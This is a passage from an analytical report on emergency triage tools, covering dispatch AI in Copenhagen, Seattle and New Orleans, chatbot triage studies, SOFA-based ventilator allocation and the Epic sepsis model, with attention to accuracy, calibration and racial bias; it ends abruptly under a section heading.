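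An alert can change the response only if the dispatcher had not planned to treat the call as a cardiac arrest, and those alerts were usually wrong. Blomberg and colleagues counted 4,283 false alerts across both groups. In 1,519 of these cases, the patient had received less than the full cardiac-arrest response. Following every alert would have sent the full response to those 1,519 patients and caught 54 more arrests. Alerts that would have changed the response were therefore right in 54 of 1,573 cases, or about one in 29. A dispatcher who has just heard the patient talking in the background has good reason to ignore such an alert.

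Perhaps the dispatchers should still have followed the alerts. Doing so would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, and a missed cardiac arrest is often fatal. That increase is reasonable if a service has ambulances to spare, but not if it has run out.

The software also gave dispatchers little help in telling correct alerts from false ones. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, which uses Copenhagen as a case study, points out that the software did not explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more. But training dispatchers to comply with alerts would make them follow the false ones too, unless the model also produced fewer of those. Dispatchers in the trial showed little sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other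 evidence contradicts it.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's Fire Department uses Corti's software to find callers who may not need an ambulance. Most public information about this comes from a Seattle Times investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Since December 2023 the software has analysed every 911 medical call as it happens. When it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty.

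The nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The line belongs to American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. AMR's ambulances generally have to meet the city's time standards, but in 2022 the department exempted the ones nurses order. The city doesn't track how long callers wait for them.

False alerts are therefore more dangerous in Seattle than in Copenhagen. Copenhagen's false cardiac-arrest alerts cause over-triage, which wastes ambulance trips. In Seattle, a false nurse-line prompt causes under-triage, so someone who needs an ambulance may wait hours for it, and the delay would not appear in city records.

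Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began, a department spokesperson said in May 2026. Corti had put the increase at 50% in a 2024 news release, crediting the figure to the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who also co-authored both Copenhagen studies. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The increase alone does not show that the system works. If the additional callers had minor problems, the prompts freed ambulances for others, but if some of them were seriously ill, the prompts did harm. The department has published no outcome measures that could show which happened. There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase the prompts caused.

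The prompts were supposed to make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they didn't. Sayre said in 2025 that dispatchers still transferred callers at different rates. This can happen if dispatchers who already transferred many callers also follow the most prompts. He still considered the system validated and wanted to turn it on for more serious calls. That seems premature because the system has missed its stated goal and nobody has reported what happened to the callers.

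The best-known death connected with the nurse line happened before the AI prompts began in December 2023, although some incident databases link it to them. In 2022, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan called 911, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. Her case is still relevant to the prompts because the same lax rules apply to callers whom dispatchers now transfer after a prompt.

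In 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that AI could worsen racial or gender bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, a reprint of a November 2026 Seattle Times article, almost nothing came of her recommendations. The department did not tell callers about the AI, and the city never assessed it under its surveillance ordinance. Public disclosure matters for legitimacy and lets outsiders notice problems.

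A city council committee questioned fire officials later in 2026. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Fire Chief Harold Scoggins stressed that dispatchers were still in control. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details. Committee chair Bob Kettle wanted the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards for them. AMR, which had signed a new five-year contract the year before, would have to agree to this.

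The city has since published an assessment of a Corti product, but not of the call prompts. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (31 August 2026) covers a pilot in which an app transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app before starting it and patients can refuse, but people who call 911 have not been notified or given a choice.

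### Duplicate calls in New Orleans

New Orleans uses AI for a much narrower task, screening duplicate reports of car crashes. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* reports that the tool, from the technology company Carbyne, can answer a call only when all human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a previously reported crash. If the caller is reporting the same crash, the AI can provide an update. It sends everyone else to a person. The local 911 agency has used the tool for about two years and says it has safeguards to ensure callers can reach a human.

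This design addresses the repeat calls that kept London's backlog growing in 1992. It also limits the harm from a mistake, because fixed rules about staffing and distance exclude most callers before the AI judges any call. The AI could still treat a call as a duplicate when the caller has something new to report, such as a second collision nearby or a passenger who has stopped breathing.

### Chatbots as triage nurses

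Many people now get advice from chatbots built on large language models before they call anyone. If a chatbot tells someone with an emergency to see a doctor tomorrow, a dispatcher may never hear about it. Researchers tested this kind of triage several times in 2026 and got very different results.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases, in 16 versions each, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the tool advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

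But the 64 responses came from only four written cases, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look critically ill. In borderline cases, it also changed its advice more often when family or friends played down the symptoms.

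OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool, according to Pulse, a publication for British doctors. A replication partly supports this objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic version of each of the four emergency cases. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses. When the same cases were written in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, the rate rose to 50%, but every response counted as an error advised getting care the same day, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could use its own words.

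The 51.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the effect of the answer format is a problem for dispatch software, which needs a single priority code for each call, much like the letter in these tests. A model that gives good advice in conversation could still assign the wrong code.

Three other tests used more cases. Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and other lung conditions (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). Heerschap, Foote and colleagues compared a language model with and without added triage rules on 10,030 cases from a database of hospital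 records (*Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, 2026).

| Test | Systems | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergency responses | 64.8% of non-urgent responses |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models, original prompt | 17% of emergency responses | Not comparable |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk questions | 5% to 7% |
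| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Heerschap and colleagues | Language model alone | 13.1% of all cases | 29.5% of all cases |
| Heerschap and colleagues | Language model with added rules | 29.8% of all cases | 27.4% of all cases |

The rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different conditions, scales and denominators. In the hospital cases, the language model did much worse on the sickest patients than it did overall. It rated 67.1% of cases in the most urgent category too low, almost always by one level. With the added rules, that share rose to 85.1%.

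The rules did make the model more consistent. In a smaller test that repeated each case 20 times, the version with rules assigned each case the same urgency level every time, while the plain model gave its most common answer in about 85% of runs. Seattle also wanted consistency from its prompts, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

The psychiatric test suggests that some of these errors would be fairly easy to correct. The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. In the first section's terms, their discrimination was better than their calibration. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Adjusting each chatbot's levels improved its accuracy without making it miss more emergencies, but Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

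A call centre could not use the chatbots' ratings of their own confidence to decide which calls a person should check. The ratings were high for 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

Human triage is not perfect either. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for the older model GPT-4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. A chatbot's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well staff would do on the same cases. The models also change quickly, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that the ChatGPT Health results describe a single point in time. Newer versions are not always safer. In four comparisons between older and newer chatbots from the same model family, Weilnhammer and colleagues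 found that the newer one recognised more emergencies in two, fewer in one and the same share in the other.

### What a surge would change

Almost none of this evidence comes from a disaster. The Copenhagen trial ended in December 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the chatbot tests used written cases or old records. New Orleans' tool does operate when every call-taker is busy, but a few crashes at rush hour can cause that.

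More calls would make the alerts less reliable even if the model worked as well as before. If a disaster doubled the number of other calls in Copenhagen while the number of cardiac arrests stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall from 17.8% to about 10%. If frightened and breathless callers also doubled the false-alarm rate, it would fall to about 5%, or one correct alert in 20. Dispatchers would get these extra alerts when they have the least time to check them and the fewest ambulances to send.

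The audio would probably be worse too. Blomberg and colleagues mention background noise and conflicting information as difficulties on ordinary calls, and a storm or an explosion brings more of both. Disasters may also bring more calls from people whose accents are rare in the training data, such as tourists, or from people speaking a second language under stress. If speech recognition works less well for these callers, the classifier will miss more of their emergencies, and a single average accuracy figure would not show this.

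Duplicate calls would also be a problem. Blomberg and colleagues excluded repeated calls about the same incident from their main comparison, so the trial can't show how well alerts work when 50 people report one collapsed building. A model that assesses each call separately could produce 50 alerts. New Orleans' 200-metre rule works for a crash at a known location, but people can see a large fire from kilometres away, and a flood has no single location.

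Unfamiliar symptoms, such as Melbourne's sudden wave of asthma in 2016, may be the most dangerous change. A worsening asthma attack is also what ChatGPT Health under-triaged most often. A nurse-line model trained on ordinary calls might rate a caller with mild wheezing as low-risk, which would usually be right, but not on an evening like Melbourne's. Dispatchers make different mistakes, so some would probably send an ambulance. A single model could repeat its mistake on hundreds of similar calls before anyone learned what had happened to the first patients.

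The software might also fail to keep up with the number of calls. During the Copenhagen trial, the emergency service received 226,130 calls, but the model processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small. The trial took place in ordinary conditions, and a surge brings many more calls at once.

Emergency services could test much of this without putting callers at risk. They could run a model on recordings from past surges, with added noise and duplicate calls. They could also run it during the next storm or heatwave with its alerts hidden, as they were for half of the calls in the Copenhagen study, and later compare the alerts with what happened to the patients.

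## Did ventilator triage scores identify the patients most likely to survive?

The scores predicted survival only weakly. Most American plans for rationing ventilators rely on SOFA, a score that measures organ failure. In several studies of critically ill COVID-19 patients, SOFA predicted survival only slightly better than chance, and age was a better predictor. Simulations suggest that the plans would still have saved more lives than a lottery, though some only by a small margin. The plans use fixed scores and cutoffs, without machine learning.

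Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers who scored patients afterwards or simulated a shortage with hospital records. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) mention one real case of ventilator rationing in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*. It and happened in New York City in spring 2020 and followed the state's guideline, but they give no details of the patient or the score. Their source for the case is an article by the bioethicist Joseph Fins. New York State never formally invoked crisis standards of care, but according to the New York State Bar Association, Fins wrote that the city resorted to them anyway, "despite public declarations to the contrary". Other cases may have gone unpublished.

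### How six organs become a priority group

SOFA stands for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It adds up six subscores, each from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure), so the total runs from 0 to 24. An invented patient with failing lungs and weak kidneys might score like this:

| Organ system | What staff measure | Subscore |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood, relative to the oxygen supplied | 3 |
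| Circulation | Blood pressure, and any drugs that support it | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, a waste product in the blood | 2 |
| Liver | Bilirubin | 0 |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count | 0 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a test of consciousness | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

The designers of the SOFA score wanted to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that the score was not meant to forecast who would survive. But SOFA is simple, treats every patient by the same rule, and leaves a record that others can check. Later studies also linked higher scores to death in many kinds of patients. Once a few protocols were in print, many hospitals and states copied them. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment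 Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, attribute this to the protocols' publication in prominent journals and availability early in the pandemic.

New York State wrote one of the best-known protocols, the Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic. Staff first exclude patients who would probably die even with full treatment, such as some people with severe burns or an unwitnessed cardiac arrest. They then sort the others by SOFA score. Red patients (7 or less) have the highest priority, yellow patients (8 to 11) come next, and blue patients (12 or more) get a ventilator only if any are left over. If there are too few ventilators for a group, staff choose among its patients at random.

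A patient who gets a ventilator has it for a trial period. Staff then recalculate the score, and a patient who is getting worse, or not improving enough, can drop to the blue category and lose the ventilator to someone else. Researchers call this *back-end triage*, and they call the initial decision about who gets a ventilator *front-end triage*.

Cutoffs differ between protocols. The hypothetical patient with a score of 6 would be in the top group in New York and under a protocol developed in Maryland, but in the second group under one from Pennsylvania. Massachusetts converted SOFA scores into one to four points and added up to four more for serious long-term illness or a short life expectancy. Under an Oregon flowchart, *Critical Care Triage Algorithm* (2022), staff adjust for chronic kidney disease, pause to check for bias, break ties with a blinded random draw and re-evaluate patients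 at least every 48 to 72 hours. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on ventilator allocation in only 26 states.

### SOFA against age

*SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* compares the AUROC of SOFA with that of age (0.5 is chance) in three sets of patients:

| Patients | SOFA | Age |
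|---|---|---|
| In hospital with COVID-19 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| In intensive care with COVID-19 | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| In intensive care without COVID-19 | 0.735 | 0.628 |

SOFA was the better predictor for ordinary intensive care patients, on whom researchers had mostly tested it, but the worse one for COVID-19 patients. This is a clear case of distribution shift, and checking the score on older records could not have revealed it.

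Hermsen and colleagues got similar results in 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between 2020 and 2022. They selected the patients so that 90% had COVID-19, as in a severe surge. They fitted their models to patients around Chicago and tested them on patients around St. Louis, where SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54. New York's three priority groups had an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. A combination of SOFA and age reached 0.62, which is still not good but clearly better than SOFA alone. Two earlier studies of ventilated patients, one of them in *JAMA* in 2021, also found that age did better than SOFA.

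SOFA's errors were large for both the youngest and the oldest patients. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. It predicted that 14% of patients over 80 would die, but 31% did.

The combined score is

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

and a lower total means a higher priority. Each extra decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Take a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 and a 35-year-old with a score of 10. New York's guideline puts the 70-year-old in the red group and the 35-year-old in yellow. The combined scores are 17.5 and 14.4, so the 35-year-old would come first.

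Many states had removed age from their plans or given it less weight after disability complaints and federal civil rights guidance in 2020. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law allows more use of age than the states assumed, since their score uses it only to estimate short-term survival. Leaving age out made the plans less accurate at identifying the patients most likely to survive, which was the stated aim of most of them.

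### Why SOFA loses its grip

A sum of six subscores separates patients best when their organs fail in different combinations. In severe COVID-19, the lungs usually fail first and most severely. A patient who needs life support for respiratory failure typically has a lung subscore of 3 or 4, so that subscore can separate two candidates by at most one point. If their other organs are working fairly well, most of the remaining difference in their totals comes from small abnormalities that may have little to do with survival.

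Considering only patients who need ventilators makes this worse. Among all patients in hospital with COVID-19, many pairs include one patient who is plainly much sicker than the other, and SOFA ranks those pairs correctly. A ventilator protocol never has to rank them, because the healthier patient doesn't need a ventilator, so only the hard comparisons are left. In the table above, both SOFA and age are less accurate in intensive care than in the hospital as a whole, but age loses less accuracy.

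Sorting patients into priority groups then discards some of the information in SOFA scores. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, studied 3,707 admissions of ventilated adults in Rochester, New York. In 86% of them, the patient had a SOFA score of 7 or less when ventilation began. New York's protocol would have put all of these patients in the red, highest-priority group and chosen among them at random. Survival was 76% in the red group, 56% in the middle group and 48% in the lowest-priority group. A rough calculation from these figures gives an AUROC of about 0.57. A randomly chosen patient who survived and a randomly chosen patient who died would be in the same priority group about 70% of the time.

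Some evidence is more favorable to SOFA. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* argues that a score covering several organs may suit COVID-19 because the disease affects the heart, the clotting system and the brain as well as the lungs. *Derivation and external validation of predictive models for invasive mechanical ventilation* cites a study by Fayed and colleagues in which SOFA had an AUROC of 0.883 for patients with COVID-19 and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

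Differences in timing could explain part of the disagreement. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first SOFA score had an AUROC of 0.57, while the average over the whole stay had 0.77. Later scores predict death better because organs tend to fail before a patient dies, but staff must allocate ventilators before those scores are available.

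### When the score is wrong about one group

A score can look well calibrated overall and still be wrong for some groups of patients. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 1,000 people. In a group of 850, 31% die, and in the remaining group of 150, 24% die. The total is about 300 deaths, as predicted, so a check on all 1,000 patients together would not reveal the difference between the groups.

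Now suppose that the hospital gives ventilators only to patients whose predicted risk of death is 28% or less. It turns all 1,000 away. The larger group's true risk is above the cutoff, so those patients are correctly excluded under the rule. But the smaller group has a true risk of 24% and should have qualified. With ventilators, 114 of its 150 members would have survived.

Miller and colleagues looked for this kind of error in the records of 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had nearly the same spread of SOFA scores, and New York's cutoffs would have put 82.5% of Black patients and 83.0% of White patients in the top priority group. But within that group, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of White patients, so the score overestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients'. Some Black patients just outside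 the group therefore had a better chance of survival than their scores indicated.

The size of the harm is harder to estimate. Miller and colleagues raised the cutoff for Black patients by two SOFA points, the amount needed to make average mortality among patients who qualified equal across racial groups. By that standard, in a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's protocol would have wrongly given lower priority to up to 15.6% of Black patients, and New York's to 9.0%.

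Those percentages are probably too high for a rule that aims only to save the most lives. A hospital with one ventilator left has to compare the next two patients in line, rather than average outcomes among patients who already have one. At SOFA scores of 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients died. A corrected score would move some of those Black patients up in priority, but probably not everyone within two points of the cutoff.

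Creatinine is the main suspected cause. Many people with chronic kidney disease have high creatinine for years without being in immediate danger, but SOFA gives them the same points as people whose kidneys have just failed. In this cohort, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients. At the same kidney subscore, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. At the same clotting subscore, they had 9% higher odds, so some of the errors offset each other. Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. They could not establish what caused it.

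Other researchers found the same kind of error. Miller and colleagues say their results match those of Ashana and colleagues, who studied patients admitted through emergency departments. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA ranked patients about equally well in most ethnic groups but overpredicted deaths, most of all for African American and Hispanic patients, an error that a test of ranking alone would have missed.

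In 2021, Colorado switched to a modified SOFA score meant to reduce the bias from creatinine, while Oregon's flowchart corrects for chronic kidney disease directly. Oregon's approach seems better in principle, because kidney failure helps predict death and a score without creatinine loses that information. A separate cutoff for Black patients would also correct the average error, but Hermsen and colleagues consider it impossible for practical, political and legal reasons. Adding age to SOFA helped a little in their data. In St. Louis, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death, while SOFA alone predicted 13.6% and SOFA combined with age predicted 13.4%.

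### Boston, where the score was fairly accurate

Six hospitals around Boston scored their intensive care patients in April and May 2020, in case they ran out of ventilators. They never did, so nobody lost treatment because of a score. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) analysed 498 of these patients in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%).

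The numbers are so small that a few patients more or less would change the result, and the difference between Black and White patients alone was not statistically significant. But the result matters because the score did not seem to be miscalibrated. Its AUROC was 0.79 overall, 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. A calibration test found no significant error in either group, though with 79 Black patients it could easily have missed one.

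These AUROCs are also much higher than those for SOFA in the Midwest. The Massachusetts score includes long-term health as well as SOFA, and only about half of the Boston patients were on a ventilator, so more pairs of patients were easy to rank by risk.

In Boston, the Black patients were sicker than the White patients. COVID-19 had caused or complicated the hospital stays of 72% of them, compared with 32% of White patients, and their combined scores for acute and chronic illness were worse. Priority did not differ significantly by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it. A perfectly accurate score would have produced much the same pattern. If a community has more infections and worse health because of how people live and work, prioritising the patients most likely to survive will favour other communities. Better prediction can't change that, and whether to accept it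 is an ethical question.

After advocates objected that counting long-term illnesses would hurt Black patients and people with disabilities, Massachusetts replaced those points in late April 2020 with doctors' estimates of whether a patient would live one year or five. In the Boston data, the total score differed significantly by race but none of its parts did, so the data don't show that the illness points caused the difference.

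Results from other hospitals are mixed. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, from Connecticut, reports that Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients but no significant difference in deaths, as expected if SOFA overestimates their risk. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021), from Miami, found no significant link between race and priority. Miller and colleagues reply that this study counted how many people were in each priority group but did not compare how many survived. In their own data, the groups also looked almost equal before they counted deaths.

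### Do the goals conflict?

Debates about triage often assume that a hospital must choose between saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and treating racial groups equally. Herington and colleagues tested this with the Rochester patients. They simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, 1,000 times over, and assumed that anyone without a ventilator would die. They compared five protocols with a lottery:

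| Protocol | Lives saved per 1,000 patients | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients | Lives per 1,000 Black patients | Lives per 1,000 Hispanic patients | Lives per 1,000 White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
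| New York 2015 (SOFA groups) | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA groups and illness) | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

All figures are gains over the lottery. The protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, except that the New York and Maryland protocols swapped ranks by a trivial margin. Younger patients were more likely to survive and had more years ahead of them, so favouring them saved more lives and more life-years. Two thirds of these patients did not have COVID-19, so the advantage of favouring younger patients was not confined to that disease.

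New York's protocol uses the same information as the exact SOFA score but sorts patients into three wide groups, which saves 3.5 fewer lives per 1,000 patients. Some people may find that loss acceptable, since a single SOFA point can reflect a slightly late blood test, and wide groups give similar patients the same chance.

New York's protocol gave the three racial groups similar gains. Triage by age band saved far more lives overall, but the gains differed much more between the groups, mostly because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger. They were 56 and 53 years old on average, compared with 64 for the White patients.

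Herington and colleagues seem to go too far in describing New York's rule as *levelling down*, which means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without much benefit to anyone. Switching from New York's rule to age bands would save about 86 more lives per 1,000 Black patients and 133 more per 1,000 Hispanic patients, but about 9 fewer per 1,000 White patients. White patients made up three quarters of the total, so that loss matters even though the gains are larger.

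The direction of the disparity also depends on the hospital. In Rochester, White patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, while in Connecticut the reverse was true. Rochester has two major hospital systems, and the researchers suspect that poorer Black and Hispanic patients more often went to the one not studied. A state can't tell from one hospital's data which groups its rule will favour elsewhere. Another problem is that the life-year figures use life tables that differ by race, so saving someone from a group with a shorter life expectancy counts for less.

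The simulation probably understates what ranking can achieve, because each patient competed with only one other, chosen at random. A hospital that ranked all its waiting patients together could pass over those with the worst prospects. The understatement should be largest in a mild shortage, when both patients in most simulated pairs got ventilators without any ranking. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age bands saved only 5 lives per 1,000.

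### Taking a ventilator away

Herington and colleagues left out reassessment, which may be the step that matters most. Walsh and colleagues simulated it with patients from a New York City hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. Rationing began once demand passed 250 ventilators, lasted 15 days, and affected about 164 of 674 patients. About 154 of those patients had a ventilator and lost it at reassessment, while about 10 never got one.

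The patients who would have lost their ventilators under the guideline had in fact kept them, and about 44% survived. Of the new patients who would have received those ventilators, about 35% survived. The guideline would therefore have moved ventilators to patients with a lower survival rate, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06) and could be chance. Even if both groups had been equally likely to survive, there would have been no point in moving ventilators from one to the other.

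The guideline seems to have given COVID-19 patients too little time to improve. Nearly half of the patients who lost a ventilator had been on it for a week or more and had either a SOFA score of 8 to 11 or a low score that wasn't improving. The guideline counts this as a bad sign, but 61% of these patients had survived. Patients in this cohort typically spent 12 days on a ventilator. A trial period suited to a disease that resolves quickly will take ventilators away from many patients who are recovering slowly.

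Some patients got top priority partly because nobody had measured how ill they were. Like many hospitals, the researchers counted any missing subscore as normal. About half of the daily scores lacked at least one subscore, often because staff had not ordered a liver test or could not assess the consciousness of a patient on paralysing drugs. Of the patients in the red (top-priority) group on the day they went on a ventilator, 31% had three or more subscores missing. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same rate as in the blue group.

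Walsh and colleagues then revised the rule to rank blue patients by their current SOFA score instead of choosing among them at random. The share of rationed patients who would otherwise have survived fell from 44% to 25%. More patients lost or missed out on a ventilator, about 188 instead of 164, because the original rule had left some ventilators with people who soon died, which freed the machines anyway. Even so, there were roughly 47 avoidable deaths among the rationed patients instead of 73. However, the researchers designed and tested the revision on the same patients, so it may do less well in the next pandemic.

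Either version would be hard to carry out. On the worst simulated day, 29 people lost their ventilators under the original guideline. A triage committee would have had to confirm each decision, and staff would have had to tell the families.

### Compared with a lottery or a doctor's judgement

A score that predicts survival poorly can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse. The simplest alternative is a lottery, which needs no blood tests, gives every patient the same chance and makes no predictions that could be miscalibrated. Some ethicists have proposed lotteries as a way to avoid racial disparities.

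Riviello and colleagues compared the Massachusetts score with a lottery for the 244 Boston patients who had been on ventilators. With only enough ventilators for the top-priority group, 140 people would have gone without. The score would have led to 76 additional deaths and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.06). With enough for everyone except the lowest-priority group, 30 people would have gone without, and the score would have led to 8 additional deaths and the lottery to 23. This suggests that the score was good at identifying a few patients who were very likely to die even with a ventilator, but much less useful for ranking everyone else.

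The lottery also didn't clearly help Black patients, since neither method led to consistently fewer deaths within any racial group. If only the top-priority group had received ventilators, an additional 44% of Black patients and 29% of the others would have died under the score. A lottery would spread deaths more evenly on average, but more people would die in total, including some Black patients whom the score would have saved. In the Rochester simulation, every protocol, including those that used an uncorrected SOFA score, saved more Black patients than the lottery did.

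So the data support the case for triage scores over a lottery, at least for hospital survival. That case is weakest for New York's guideline. In the Rochester simulation, it saved 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than the lottery, and the simulation left out reassessment, the step at which the guideline did worst in New York City.

None of the studies above asked doctors to rank the same patients without the score, so it is unknown whether the score or bedside judgement would have saved more people. Doctors can take account of things that SOFA ignores, such as a patient's frailty or how their condition has changed in the last few hours, but they may also be inconsistent or biased. Walsh and colleagues value a score partly because it spares clinicians some of the distress of deciding and makes it possible to hold someone accountable. They also think a good triage committee might notice differences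 in prognosis that the guideline misses.

Scores and doctors' judgement are not fully separate in practice. In Boston, the later version of the score depended on each doctor's estimate of how long the patient would live. Many hospitals would also have relied on bedside judgement, whatever their plans said. The Hospitalist (2021) describes a study in which clinicians and hospital leaders found that crisis plans were often too general for the problems they faced.

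When nobody decides who should get a ventilator, the default is first come, first served, and a ventilator stays with whoever got it first. This favours people who live near a hospital and seek help early. It also avoids the most harmful mistake in the New York simulation, which was taking ventilators from patients who were slowly recovering. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (*Simulating crisis triage*, 2026) have built a simulation that compares first come, first served with a lottery and six scoring protocols, including reassessment, on the same New York patients. They published the method in May 2026 but had not yet released the results.

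## What happened to hospital prediction models when COVID-19 arrived?

Many hospital prediction models became less accurate when COVID-19 arrived, though by varying amounts and often on only one measure of accuracy. Some still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their risk estimates matched actual outcomes less closely. A widely used sepsis-warning model raised so many alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off. Most of the systems in this section use machine learning, unlike the ventilator scores in the previous section.

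### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want to catch sepsis early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis. The company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

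This first version is a *penalised logistic regression*. It multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The developers fitted the weights to past cases, with a penalty on large weights so that chance patterns count for less. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if it reaches a preset threshold.

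The Epic Sepsis Model was weak even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays, far below Epic's own figure. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold does not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

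### More alerts from fewer patients

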